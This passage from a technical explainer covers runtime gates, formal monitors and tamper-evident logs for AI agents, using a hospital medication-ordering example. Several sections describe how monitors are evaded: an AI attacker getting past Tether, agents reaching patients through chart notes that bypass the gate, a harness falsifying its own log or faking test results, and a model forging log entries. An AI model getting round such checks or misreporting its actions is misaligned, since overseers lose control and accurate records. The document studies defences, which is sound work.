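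Consider a different version of the hospital's sedative pump, in which the agent chooses each hour between giving a dose and waiting. A dose raises the patient's level by two steps in that hour. In the next hour the level may rise by up to two more, as the body absorbs the rest. Otherwise it never rises. The rule is that the level never reaches 7. Engineers build the shield in four steps:

1. They turn the rule into a small state machine with an unsafe state, which here is level 7.
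2. They describe everything the patient's body might do after each action. They need only the possibilities, without probabilities.
3. They treat the problem as a game in which the body always responds in the worst way. A program marks the unsafe state, then marks any state in which every available action could lead to a marked one. It repeats this until it finds no more.
4. The shield blocks every action that could lead to a marked state.

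In this example, the program marks level 7, then levels 5 and 6 when the body is still absorbing a dose, because even waiting could then lead to 7. It then stops because waiting is safe in every other state. The shield therefore blocks a dose at level 3, which would take the patient to level 5 and could then raise the level by up to two more. A simpler gate that only checked whether the level could reach 7 in the next hour would have allowed that dose. The shield permits a dose at level 2 when nothing is left to absorb, because the level can't rise above 6.

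A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. As long as the system starts in an unmarked state, at least one safe action is always available. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on tasks including a simulated car and the game Pac-Man.

The guarantee depends on the description in step 2, so a pump fault missing from that description would invalidate it. The method also needs a manageable set of states, which nobody has for an agent that reads charts and writes messages. Gates for today's agents usually skip the game and check only the history and the proposed action. Because they don't look ahead as the shield does, they may let an agent reach a position in which the gate blocks every useful action.

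### Cedar and Dogwood

Most hospital or office agents act through tool calls, which are requests with named fields such as patient, drug and dose. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, developed Cedar, a language for writing rules about such requests. Each rule either permits or forbids an action. The gate blocks an action if any rule forbids it or if no rule permits it.

Cedar judges one request at a time, so the same request always gets the same answer. This makes the rules easy to analyse, because a solver can consider every possible request without considering what came before. Here is R2 in the style of Cedar, for high-risk drugs only:

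```
permit (principal, action == Action::"SendOrder", resource)
when { context.approved };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is the system that receives it. Trusted hospital software sets "approved" to true if a pharmacist has approved the same drug and dose for the same patient in the past 24 hours. If the agent could set this field itself, it could bypass the rule.

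In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on past actions. Any valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. The version of R2 below follows a pattern for single-use approvals in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"SendOrder", resource)
when temporal {
  !Action::"SendOrder"::response{
     eventResource: resource,
     input.patient: context.input.patient,
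     input.drug: context.input.drug,
     input.dose: context.input.dose }
  since within 24h
  Action::"GetApproval"::response{
     eventResource: resource,
     input.patient: context.input.patient,
     input.drug: context.input.drug,
     input.dose: context.input.dose,
     output.approved: true }
};
```

The gate records a "response" event when a tool call succeeds, and the exclamation mark means "no". The rule permits an order if a pharmacist approved this patient, drug and dose within the past 24 hours and the agent has not completed such an order since that approval. In both languages, another rule permits the agent to ask for approval.

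Suppose the agent makes five tool calls for patient 17, all about drug 4:

| Time | Tool call | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Send 300 mg | Block | Block |
| 09:05 | Ask for approval of 300 mg, which the pharmacist gives | Allow | Allow |
| 09:10 | Send 350 mg | Block | Block |
| 09:12 | Send 300 mg | Allow | Allow |
| 09:20 | Send 300 mg again | Allow | Block |

At 09:20 the approval is still on file, so the Cedar rule allows the patient's second dose. Dogwood blocks it because the agent has completed an order since the approval. The Cedar rule would also work if the engineers had the hospital software cross off used approvals. But then the software would be enforcing the single-use condition, and an analysis of the Cedar rule would not reveal a bug in the software.

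According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Cedar's analysis tools don't support Dogwood's conditions on past tool calls, and checks can take longer as the history of those calls grows. Engineers also have to trust the timestamps and store the history reliably.

A rule that looks correct can fail when an agent sends several requests at once. In AWS's example, an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers permits all three because none has completed yet, but a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. R2 above has the same flaw. If the agent sends two identical orders at once, neither has completed, so the gate permits both. Replacing "response" with "request" for the orders doesn't help, because the current order counts as a request and would block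 itself. The hospital could instead have the gate wait for the pharmacy's reply to each order before considering the next.

Another limit, described in AWS's *Temporal policies*, is that the service keeps a separate history for each session and the caller supplies the session's ID. A new session starts every count from zero, so AWS warns that these counts don't restrain a determined caller. This is harmless for R2, since a new session contains no approvals and the gate blocks the order. But it is dangerous for the daily dose limit, because the total would leave out doses ordered in earlier sessions. The total would also leave out anything a doctor had ordered by hand. The gate should therefore take the daily total from the patient's medication record, which covers every session and every prescriber.

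### What four recent monitors prove

A gate can easily check an order with named fields, but it can't reliably predict what a coding agent's commands and scripts will do from their text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records what the command does and translates this into abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the rules allow all of these actions, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

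Tether gives every file a sensitivity label, and when a command copies data, the label goes with it. In one example, Tether lets an agent upload a status report to an outside site. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks the second upload because the report now has the inventory's label.

Sistla and colleagues used a language model to search for proofs about their 24 rules and used Lean to check the proofs. They proved seven properties for action sequences of any length, including that data labelled secret never enters the agent's working memory. However, the proofs cover only abstract actions, and no proof shows that Tether translates real commands into the right abstract actions. The trusted base includes the operating system's core, the tracing software, the network proxy and Lean, so it is far larger than that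 of a gate for medication orders.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a system called Agent-C in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. It checks a tool call while the model is still writing it, and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. They prove that if the calls so far comply with the rules, adding any call that Agent-C returns keeps the sequence compliant. The proof assumes that no other program changes the data that the rules depend on. In a hospital, where nurses update charts all day, Agent-C would have to check the chart and send the order as a single step.

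The other two monitors offer weaker formal evidence. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate the written instructions for an agent's tools into rules, and the solver Z3 then checks the record of the agent's calls against those rules. The verdict follows from the rules and the record, but the translation may be wrong. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) expresses four rules from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in three different languages. It compares the first version with each of the others, on 400 and 720 test runs, and finds no disagreement. That is good evidence against coding errors, but the comparison would not catch a misreading of the law shared by all three versions.

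### Violations blocked, tasks lost and delay

Only Kamath and colleagues measured what happens to an agent's work after one of its actions is blocked. They used 165 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, plus 34 in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the rules. Without Agent-C, GPT-5 followed the rules in 92% of the ordinary shop tasks and 71% of the ordinary airline tasks. With Agent-C, every run followed the rules, as the theorem implies.

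More surprisingly, the agents also completed more tasks. GPT-5's completion rate rose from 71% to 74% in the shop and from 38% to 43% at the airline. Tasks completed by breaking a rule don't count, so the gain means that some agents found a permitted way to do the job. The smaller model Qwen3-32B went from 26% to 53% in the shop, but its ordinary tasks took 44% longer, averaging 480 seconds instead of 333.

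The remaining tests replayed recorded behaviour, so they show what a monitor would block but not whether the agent would have recovered. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in two collections of coding-agent runs and flagged 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and a hospital might well want to know about such edits. In another 17, a command such as a search through every folder had opened sensitive files, and Tether treated the agent as having read them.

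The perfect score covers only runs whose every action Tether could model, and Sistla and colleagues refined the rules using runs from the same benchmarks. In a separate test, they told an AI attacker to get past the monitor. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at first and in none after two rounds of fixing bugs in the tracing software that the proofs about the rules couldn't have revealed.

For comparison, Sistla and colleagues ran Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model to judge each command. It blocked 315 of the 344 attacks and flagged 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave it Tether's rules, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks.

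VIGIL detected 69 of 72 rule-breaking runs and flagged 8 of 80 harmless ones. An ordinary language model that judged whole runs detected 48 of the 72. VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run, including 0.27 seconds for the solver. It spent nearly all the remaining time translating the rules, which a hospital could do once in advance.

Kahani and colleagues set up an agent that never refuses a request, so that the results would measure the monitor alone. In 1,600 dialogues, simulated users tried to get the agent to misuse personal data. When the monitor had correct labels for the data in each message, it stopped every violation the agent attempted and blocked none of 400 legitimate dialogues.

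| Monitor | Violations caught | Effect on ordinary work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sistla and colleagues | 344 of 344 | Flagged 74 of 1,590 runs | Tracing slowed the tests |
| Li and colleagues | 69 of 72 | Flagged 8 of 80 runs | 4.4 seconds per run |
| Kamath and colleagues | All | GPT-5 completed 3 to 5 points more tasks | 147 seconds per task with Qwen3-32B |
| Kahani and colleagues | All, with correct labels | Blocked 0 of 400 dialogues | About 2 millionths of a second per event |

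Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm hospital staff. If the gate wrongly flagged 4.7% of 2,000 orders a day, staff would face 94 false alarms daily. If the agent attempted one harmful order in 10,000, a real alarm would come only every five days, after about 470 false ones. R1 and R2 should produce far fewer false alarms, because the gate reads the dose from a field instead of inferring what a command did.

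### AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight, a service in preview as of December 2026, helps customers write and test these rules. It starts by blocking all tools and network destinations, and the customer decides which to open. A language model then drafts rules from materials the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes the checks that follow.

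Greenlight uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules and to look for counterexamples, which here are paths that would let an agent reach something outside its approved access. Suppose one hospital rule lets the agent copy charts into a shared folder, and another lets an outside supplier's agent open that folder. Each rule looks harmless alone, but together they give the supplier access to the charts. A solver can search all combinations of rules for such paths, whereas a tester would find this one only by thinking to try it.

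Customers can also preview which recorded calls a new rule would have blocked. This is an easy way to catch a rule that blocks everything, like some of those that Mondl and colleagues generated. It works less well for catching a rule that permits too much, because the logs may contain no example of the harm. Rules drafted from logs may also permit any bad practices recorded in them.

Once the customer approves the rules, Greenlight installs them in one of two gates, AWS's Gateway or an open-source sandbox called Strands Box. Both run outside the agent's software, so the agent can't edit the rules.

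AWS says that enforcement covers tool traffic that passes through the Gateway, and that support for multi-agent systems is still to come. Its documentation says Dogwood's conditions on past actions don't control requests between parts of a system in different AWS accounts or regions. Greenlight's analysis didn't cover such conditions when Dogwood launched, so a hospital should ask whether it does now. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage software company LoanLogics are among the early users, but so far they have described plans, not results.

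Every step needs checking because errors accumulate. If an agent makes an error in 0.1% of its steps, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. At the same rate, the hospital's agent would get through its 2,000 daily orders without an error on only about 14% of days.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent. If they all fell in one run out of ten, at a rate of 1% per step, the average would still be 0.1%, but about 90% of runs would contain no error. The calculation also leaves out errors that the agent notices and corrects. More importantly, a gate stops only the errors that break a rule. If half of all errors break a rule, a perfect gate still leaves an error rate of 0.05% per step, and the chance of an error-free run rises only to 61%.

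### What gets past a correct gate

A gate controls only the actions that pass through it. The hospital's agent can write notes in the chart as well as send orders. If a note recommends 600 mg and a nurse gives it, the dose reaches the patient without being checked against R1. The engineers have to list every way the agent can affect a patient, then close each one or put a gate on it.

A single tool call can also hide several steps. In one of the runs that VIGIL missed, an agent called a script that created an archive and deleted the original file. A rule required an integrity check in between, but the record showed only that the script had run. Tether deals with this by tracing what scripts do, but this enlarges its trusted base. The hospital could more easily give its agent a few simple tools and no ability to run scripts.

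Steps that the rules permit can also add up to harm. Li and colleagues found that instructions for a set of NVIDIA tools put no limit on retries, so an agent could keep resubmitting a failed job and run up the bill for computing time. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. The original R1 had a similar gap because it set no daily limit. A gate that keeps a record of past actions can enforce such a limit, but somebody has to write the rule first.

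Rules about the meaning of free text are even harder to check. Sistla and colleagues estimate that judging 28% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22% in the other requires understanding the content, for example to notice harmful code in a file that the agent may edit. No formal monitor can judge those runs by itself. A gate can pass the text to a language model to judge, but the guarantee then holds only if the model is right. Auto Mode sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

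Finally, the gate may make mistakes when its information is wrong, even if its rules are correct. Kahani and colleagues tested this by corrupting the labels their monitor uses to identify the personal data in each message. When they deleted 10% of the labels at random, up to 12% of the attempted violations in a category got through. When they added wrong labels at the same rate, the monitor blocked up to 16% of legitimate dialogues. With half the labels missing, as many as 60% of violations in one category succeeded. The rule against using data for undeclared purposes kept working because it didn't depend on these labels.

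The hospital should therefore choose the source of each fact as carefully as it writes the rules. Kahani and colleagues record a user's consent only when it comes from the application's own consent form, so a user's claim to have agreed yesterday doesn't count. Likewise, R2 should accept approvals only from the pharmacists' system, never from the agent's account of what a pharmacist said. A child's weight has to come from a nurse, who may enter it in pounds by mistake. The gate could catch this by comparing the entry with the last recorded weight, and hold the order if a child who weighed 19 kg in the spring now appears to weigh 44 kg.

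## Keeping logs in which tampering shows

Suppose a patient in the hospital gets twice the safe dose, and the family asks how it happened. Investigators need to know what the agent proposed, which rules the gate applied and whether a pharmacist approved the order. They also need to know that nobody has changed the records since.

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed fitting robots with the equivalent of a flight recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor readings and internal status, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presented a draft open standard for such a device, which also records the robot's control decisions. The hospital's log applies the same idea to software. But the log is a file on the hospital's own computers,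 where an administrator could edit it, so the engineers have to make edits detectable.

### Hash chains

The gate writes a log entry for every order it handles. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Order | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient 12, drug 9, 50 mg | none | 7c1e |
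| 2 | Patient 17, drug 4, 300 mg | 7c1e | a40b |
| 3 | Patient 23, drug 2, 10 mg | a40b | e93d |

If someone changes the 300 mg in entry 2 to 600 mg, the hash of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the a40b stored in entry 3. Updating the hash stored in entry 3 changes entry 3's own hash, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry too.

Unfortunately, an administrator could easily rewrite the hospital's log. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured about 48 millionths of a second per entry for a hash-chained log. At that speed, rewriting a year's 730,000 entries would take about 35 seconds. The last entry is even easier to change, because no later entry contains its hash.

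The chain is therefore useful only if someone outside the hospital, such as the health regulator, keeps a copy of a recent hash like e93d. A rewritten log would no longer contain that hash.

Checking a single order takes a lot of data, though. To confirm that entry 2 belongs to the log that ends in e93d, the regulator has to work through every entry after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that this might take 800 MB for a log of 80 million entries. Their design needs 3 KB.

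### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach's design uses a Merkle tree. It hashes each log entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. Eight entries give eight entry hashes, four hashes of pairs, two hashes of groups of four, and the root.

Suppose the regulator holds the root and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. The hospital sends entry 3 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes of entry 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The regulator hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, then the hash of the pair, then the hash of the group. If the final result equals the root, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the hospital sent it, because nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that leads to the same root.

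Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The hospital's 730,000 entries a year are more than 2^19 (524,288) but fewer than 2^20 (1,048,576), so a proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which presents a log for AI agents on personal computers, reports proofs of 448 bytes for 10,000 entries, or 14 hashes, which matches the same calculation.

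The hospital must also show, with a consistency proof, that today's log still contains everything that was in yesterday's. In Crosby and Wallach's example, a log grows from three entries to seven, and the auditor holds both roots but none of the entries. The operator sends five hashes, one each for the pair 1–2, entry 3, entry 4, the pair 5–6 and entry 7. The auditor computes the old root from the hashes for 1–2 and 3, and the new root from all five. If both results match the roots the auditor holds, the first three entries are the same in both logs, because the same hashes for those entries went into both roots.

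If an administrator changes an old order but leaves the tree unchanged, the hospital can't produce an inclusion proof for the changed order. If the administrator also rebuilds the tree to fit the change, the hospital can't produce a consistency proof between the old root and the new one.

Tamper-evident logging is fast enough for the hospital's 2,000 daily orders. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could have logged a day's orders in just over a second.

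### Who holds the checkpoints

A checkpoint is a short signed statement that gives the log's root and its number of entries. The proofs work only if somebody outside the hospital keeps old checkpoints and demands proofs against them. Zhang acknowledges that a user with full control of the computer could stop the logging program, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will audit a particular entry or checkpoint. In their design, whoever adds an entry gets a checkpoint and immediately passes it to the auditors.

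Recent entries are unprotected until the hospital sends the next checkpoint off-site. If it sends one every hour, on the hour, an administrator has until 10:00 to alter an order from 09:12 without leaving a trace.

An operator can also keep two logs. Suppose the hospital claims compensation from its AI supplier using a log in which the agent ordered 600 mg, but shows its insurer a log in which the agent ordered 300 mg. Each log has its own tree and checkpoints, and every proof is valid. The supplier and the insurer will discover the fraud only if they compare checkpoints.

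They can automate that with witnesses, which are independent computers that sign checkpoints. A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log and signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof between the two. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers accept a checkpoint only if at least three have signed it. Two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would not do. If readers require four signatures, the hospital would need three dishonest witnesses to get both checkpoints accepted.

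Witnesses receive only hashes, so the hospital can use them without disclosing patient data, but they can't check whether an entry is true. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, describes a network of 15 small purpose-built computers with custodians around the world. One team supplies the hardware and software for all 15, so a hospital that collected 15 signatures from this network would still be relying on that team. The project wants more independent operators.

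### What a blockchain adds

A public blockchain can replace the witnesses. The hospital publishes each root there, so everyone sees the same sequence of roots and no single party can change it afterwards. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared this with signed summaries, timestamping services and transparency logs, which are public Merkle logs. They found that only the blockchain lets two parties settle a dispute without agreeing in advance on whose signature or log to trust. They consider ordinary hash chains on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If the parties have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

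The hospital has little need for a blockchain because it can name its witnesses in its contracts with the supplier and the insurer. A blockchain is easier to justify for agents from two organisations that have never dealt with each other.

The cost depends on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues published 100 roots on a test network, measured the computation this required and multiplied it by assumed fees. With one root for every 100 entries, they put the cost of 100,000 entries at $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a "layer 2" network, which bundles many transactions before settling them on Ethereum. At those prices, the hospital's 7,300 roots a year would cost about $50,000 on Ethereum or $17 on the layer 2 network. Many of the cheap networks rely on a single operator to put transactions in order, which brings back some of the need for trust that the blockchain was meant to remove. The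 hospital takes 72 minutes to produce 100 orders, so it should publish roots at set times, because waiting for 100 entries would leave recent ones exposed to tampering for too long.

Some proposals give blockchains a much larger role than this. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) sets out eleven "axioms" for safe AGI, most of which depend on distributed ledgers. A ledger would hold the system's ethics, which nobody could alter or delete, and an audit trail of every component the system used. "Smart contracts", programs that run automatically on the ledger, would intervene when an AI changed too fast for people to follow.

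Carlson's audit trail is sound in principle and resembles the logs that engineers are now building. But storing an ethical rule on a ledger protects only its text. If the hospital put R1 on a blockchain, everyone could see that nobody had changed the limit, but the agent could still order twice that amount unless a gate enforced it. Smart contracts are similarly restricted, since they can cut off an AI only from resources they control. Carlson accepts that the axioms leave implementation details open and that a strict proof that they are complete may be impossible.

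### The Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python that combines these methods. It stores eight kinds of information about each action. For an order of 300 mg of drug 4 for patient 17, it would record:

- the order that the agent proposed
- the gate's verdict and the version of the rules it applied
- the pharmacist's approval
- the order as the gate actually sent it
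- the pharmacy's reply
- the chart data that the agent had read
- hashes of the software in use
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

It leaves out the model's reasoning, because the format varies between models and the content may be private. That is sensible for settling who ordered what, but investigators might want the reasoning to learn why the agent picked 300 mg.

The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100. It then hashes each tree's root together with the previous combined hash, so that a missing batch can be detected, and publishes the result on a blockchain. Recording an entry took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain text log, though about one entry in 100 took some 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch. Each entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in the plain log. A year of the hospital's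 orders would fit in less than 400 MB.

Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with simulated logs of 10,000 entries, making each kind of change at ten positions. The table shows how often their software detected it:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
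| Swap two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one edit and one deletion, both of the last entry. A second version of the log was detectable only once the roots were public. These results follow from how hashes work, so the test mainly shows that the code works as designed. It does not measure how well the recorder would resist an attacker who found a bug in it or stole its keys.

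The recorder also made it easier to search for the cause of a failure. In a simulated attack, investigators wanted the one entry that recorded a particular rule check. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, while a search of the recorder's labelled fields returned only the right one. Most of that benefit comes from the labelled fields, which a hospital could use without cryptography.

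### Entries that nobody wrote

All of this concerns whether recorded entries are unaltered (integrity), not whether the log contains every event (completeness). Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an order bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for it, but every hash is still correct.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that records written only by the audited party can never establish that it followed a rule. Suppose the hospital claims that every high-risk order in March had an approval. In one history, the agent sent orders A and B, both with approvals. In another, it also sent order C without one, and the team that runs the agent left C out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads nothing else has to reach the same verdict in both. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable",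 because the claim is true in the first history and false in the second.

Hash chains and signatures don't help, because they protect the same two entries in both histories. Outside checkpoints don't help either if they cover only what the team chose to submit. But the proof assumes that the team could have left an order out, and trusted hardware might weaken that assumption.

Disproving a claim is easier. One genuine order without an approval is enough, provided the list of approvals is complete.

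Zhao and colleagues therefore want organisations to restate their claims before anyone looks at the records. A claim should name the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Their worked example, an invented firm whose agent sends emails, is easy to adapt to the hospital.

The hospital says, "A pharmacist approves every high-risk order." The auditable version of this claim is that every high-risk order the agent sent from 1 to 31 March complied with version 3 of R2, which requires an unused approval from the past 24 hours for that patient, drug and dose. An auditor can check it against three records. The gate's log is the AI team's own account, because that team runs both the agent and the gate. Other teams run the pharmacists' system, which records approvals, and the pharmacy's computer,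 which records the orders it receives.

| What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the gate's settings, which require approval for high-risk drugs | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't show what was sent. |
| Patient 17, 300 mg: all three records agree, and the approval came first | This order complied. |
| Patient 23, 200 mg: the gate's log shows that a nurse clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, the pharmacy received the order, and the complete approval record has no approval for it | This order broke R2, so the March claim is false. |
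| Patient 31, 100 mg: the gate's log names no approval, and the hospital lost that day's approval records while moving data | This order is undecidable. |
| The gate's log is signed, its hash chain is intact, and it lists three high-risk orders for one afternoon, but the pharmacy received four from the agent's account | The fourth order is undecidable. |

In patient 23's case, a faulty gate may have accepted the nurse's click as an approval, though it wasn't a pharmacist's. The click shows only that someone using the nurse's account pressed a button, not that the nurse had read the dose.

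The approval missing for patient 31 may have existed. Losing the records is itself a failure, but an auditor who reported a breach of R2 could be accusing the hospital of something that didn't happen.

The fourth order in the last row may mean that the agent found a way around the gate, that the log dropped an entry, or that a person used the agent's account. The hospital could settle future cases by having the pharmacy's computer record which program sent each order.

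Whether a record is independent depends on who is under suspicion. The pharmacy's records are independent of the AI team but not of the hospital. If a regulator suspects the hospital's management of a cover-up, the audited party is the hospital, which writes all three records, so the proof applies again. The regulator would need evidence from outside those records, such as the drug wholesaler's delivery notes and a count of the vials on the shelf.

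### A second writer

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much a second log helps. They studied harnesses, which run AI models as agents, pass messages between the model and its tools, and usually write the only log. They added a hash chain to the log of a coding harness called aider, then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain remained valid in all 28 runs and so revealed none of the changes, but a second log that the harness could not write to exposed all of them.

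The hash chain could not detect the false entries, because the harness hashed them like any others. The test was also easy for the outside log, because the researchers knew exactly what they had falsified. The outside log recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. Software then compared the two logs. Anything found only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's log, and anything found only in the harness's log had been invented or changed.

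A harder test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, after Dai and colleagues had finalized the rules for comparing the logs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 altered records in five formats, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. The researchers then added exceptions for the harmless differences they had seen, which reduced the false alarms to one. A hospital should expect a similar period of adjustment.

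The comparison also found a fault that nobody had planted, which shows that logs can omit events even when the operator is honest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records were incomplete in 19 of 28 runs for this or a similar reason, although each one looked orderly.

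Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second log, because readers miss many alterations and have nothing to notice when something is left out. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 49% of altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of unaltered ones. Another model caught 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of unaltered ones. People voting in groups of three caught 37%.

An attacker can also try to add false entries that pass the comparison. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and asked it to do this. It failed whenever it wrote new text, but all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence passed, because the software checked only whether the sentence existed in the outside log. Letting each outside entry match only one entry in the harness's log fixed this. In the hospital, two identical orders in one log must therefore correspond to two orders in the other, or a repeated dose could go unnoticed.

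A second log can also be wrong if it records only what the model was told. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a passed one before the model saw the result, so the outside record of the conversation contained the same false result. The record of the programs that had run revealed the change in all 11 cases where a test had failed. Similarly, a faulty gate might send 600 mg to the pharmacy and report 300 mg to the agent. A copy of the agent's messages would show 300 mg, so the hospital needs the pharmacy's own record of what arrived.

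These were short coding tasks, so the results may not carry over to hospitals. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none meets the basic requirement of keeping a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The hospital could compare the gate's log with the pharmacy's every night, but by then a patient may have received an unlogged dose. It would be safer for the pharmacy to refuse any order that arrives without an inclusion proof, so that no unlogged order takes effect. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes the same idea for the certificates that identify websites. Issuers add certificates to public logs, and browsers are eventually meant to refuse any that are missing, which would force issuers to log them all.

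The scheme covers only what passes through the pharmacy. For the agent's chart notes, the hospital needs the chart system's own record of who wrote what.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to log events automatically for as long as it is in use. Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. That is short for a hospital, since a family may not complain until a year after the treatment.

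These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from the general start date of 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems now take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by EU safety law. If the hospital's agent counts as part of a medical device, the later date probably applies.

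Article 12 doesn't require hashes, witnesses or a second writer, and Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A hospital could keep a log that satisfies the article and still be unable to show that a pharmacist approved every high-risk order.

Technical standards may fill in some of this. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, reached its final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. A European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval a month later. Zhao and colleagues could not obtain either text, so it remains unclear whether either standard requires an independent record. A draft internet standard on the identity of AI agents requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum list of fields includes only the action an agent requested, not details such as the recipient. A log that met only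 this minimum could show that the agent had sent an order without showing the dose.

### Deleting personal data

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data deleted, which conflicts with a log designed to expose every deletion. If the hospital removes patient 17's orders from a hash chain, the next entry no longer has a matching predecessor. On a public blockchain, the hospital can't remove them at all. Thurzo's example of a ledger that records patient data would therefore be a mistake if the ledger were a blockchain.

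The usual remedy is to keep the personal data outside the log. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt the content of each entry and store it separately, so the log holds only a hash and basic details such as the time and the tool used. To delete the content, the hospital destroys the encryption key. Nobody can then read the order, but every hash and proof still works.

Agent Flight Recorder calculates each entry's key from a key for its batch, so that the hospital can show an auditor three entries without revealing the rest. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, destroying one entry's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because the software can calculate the entry's key again. Destroying the batch key isn't enough either if the hospital keeps the master key, from which the software calculates the batch keys. It would be simpler for the hospital to use a separate random key for each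 patient. Destroying that key and its backups would make all of the patient's entries unreadable and leave everyone else's intact.

A hash can reveal the contents of an entry if there are few enough possibilities to try. If an entry contains only a patient number, a drug and a dose, then 100,000 patients, 1,000 drugs and 100 common doses give 10 billion possible entries. An attacker with an ordinary graphics card can hash them all within minutes and look for the one that matches. The engineers should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, store that number with the encrypted content, and destroy it along with the key.

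Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the record-keeping rules and whether the remaining details still identify a person. A log that shows one order from a small clinic at 03:10 may identify the patient even without a name.

Crosby and Wallach offer a way to delete expired entries and prove that nothing else disappeared. Each hash in the tree also carries a summary of the entries below it, such as the last date the hospital must keep any of them. Once that date has passed, the hospital can discard the whole branch and keep only its hash and summary, and an auditor can confirm that every discarded entry was due for deletion.

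Deletion also lets a dishonest hospital get rid of evidence, since it could destroy the key to an overdose record and blame a privacy request. The hospital should log every deletion as a new entry with the request attached, and require someone outside the AI team to approve each deletion before anyone destroys the key.

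## Proving which system ran

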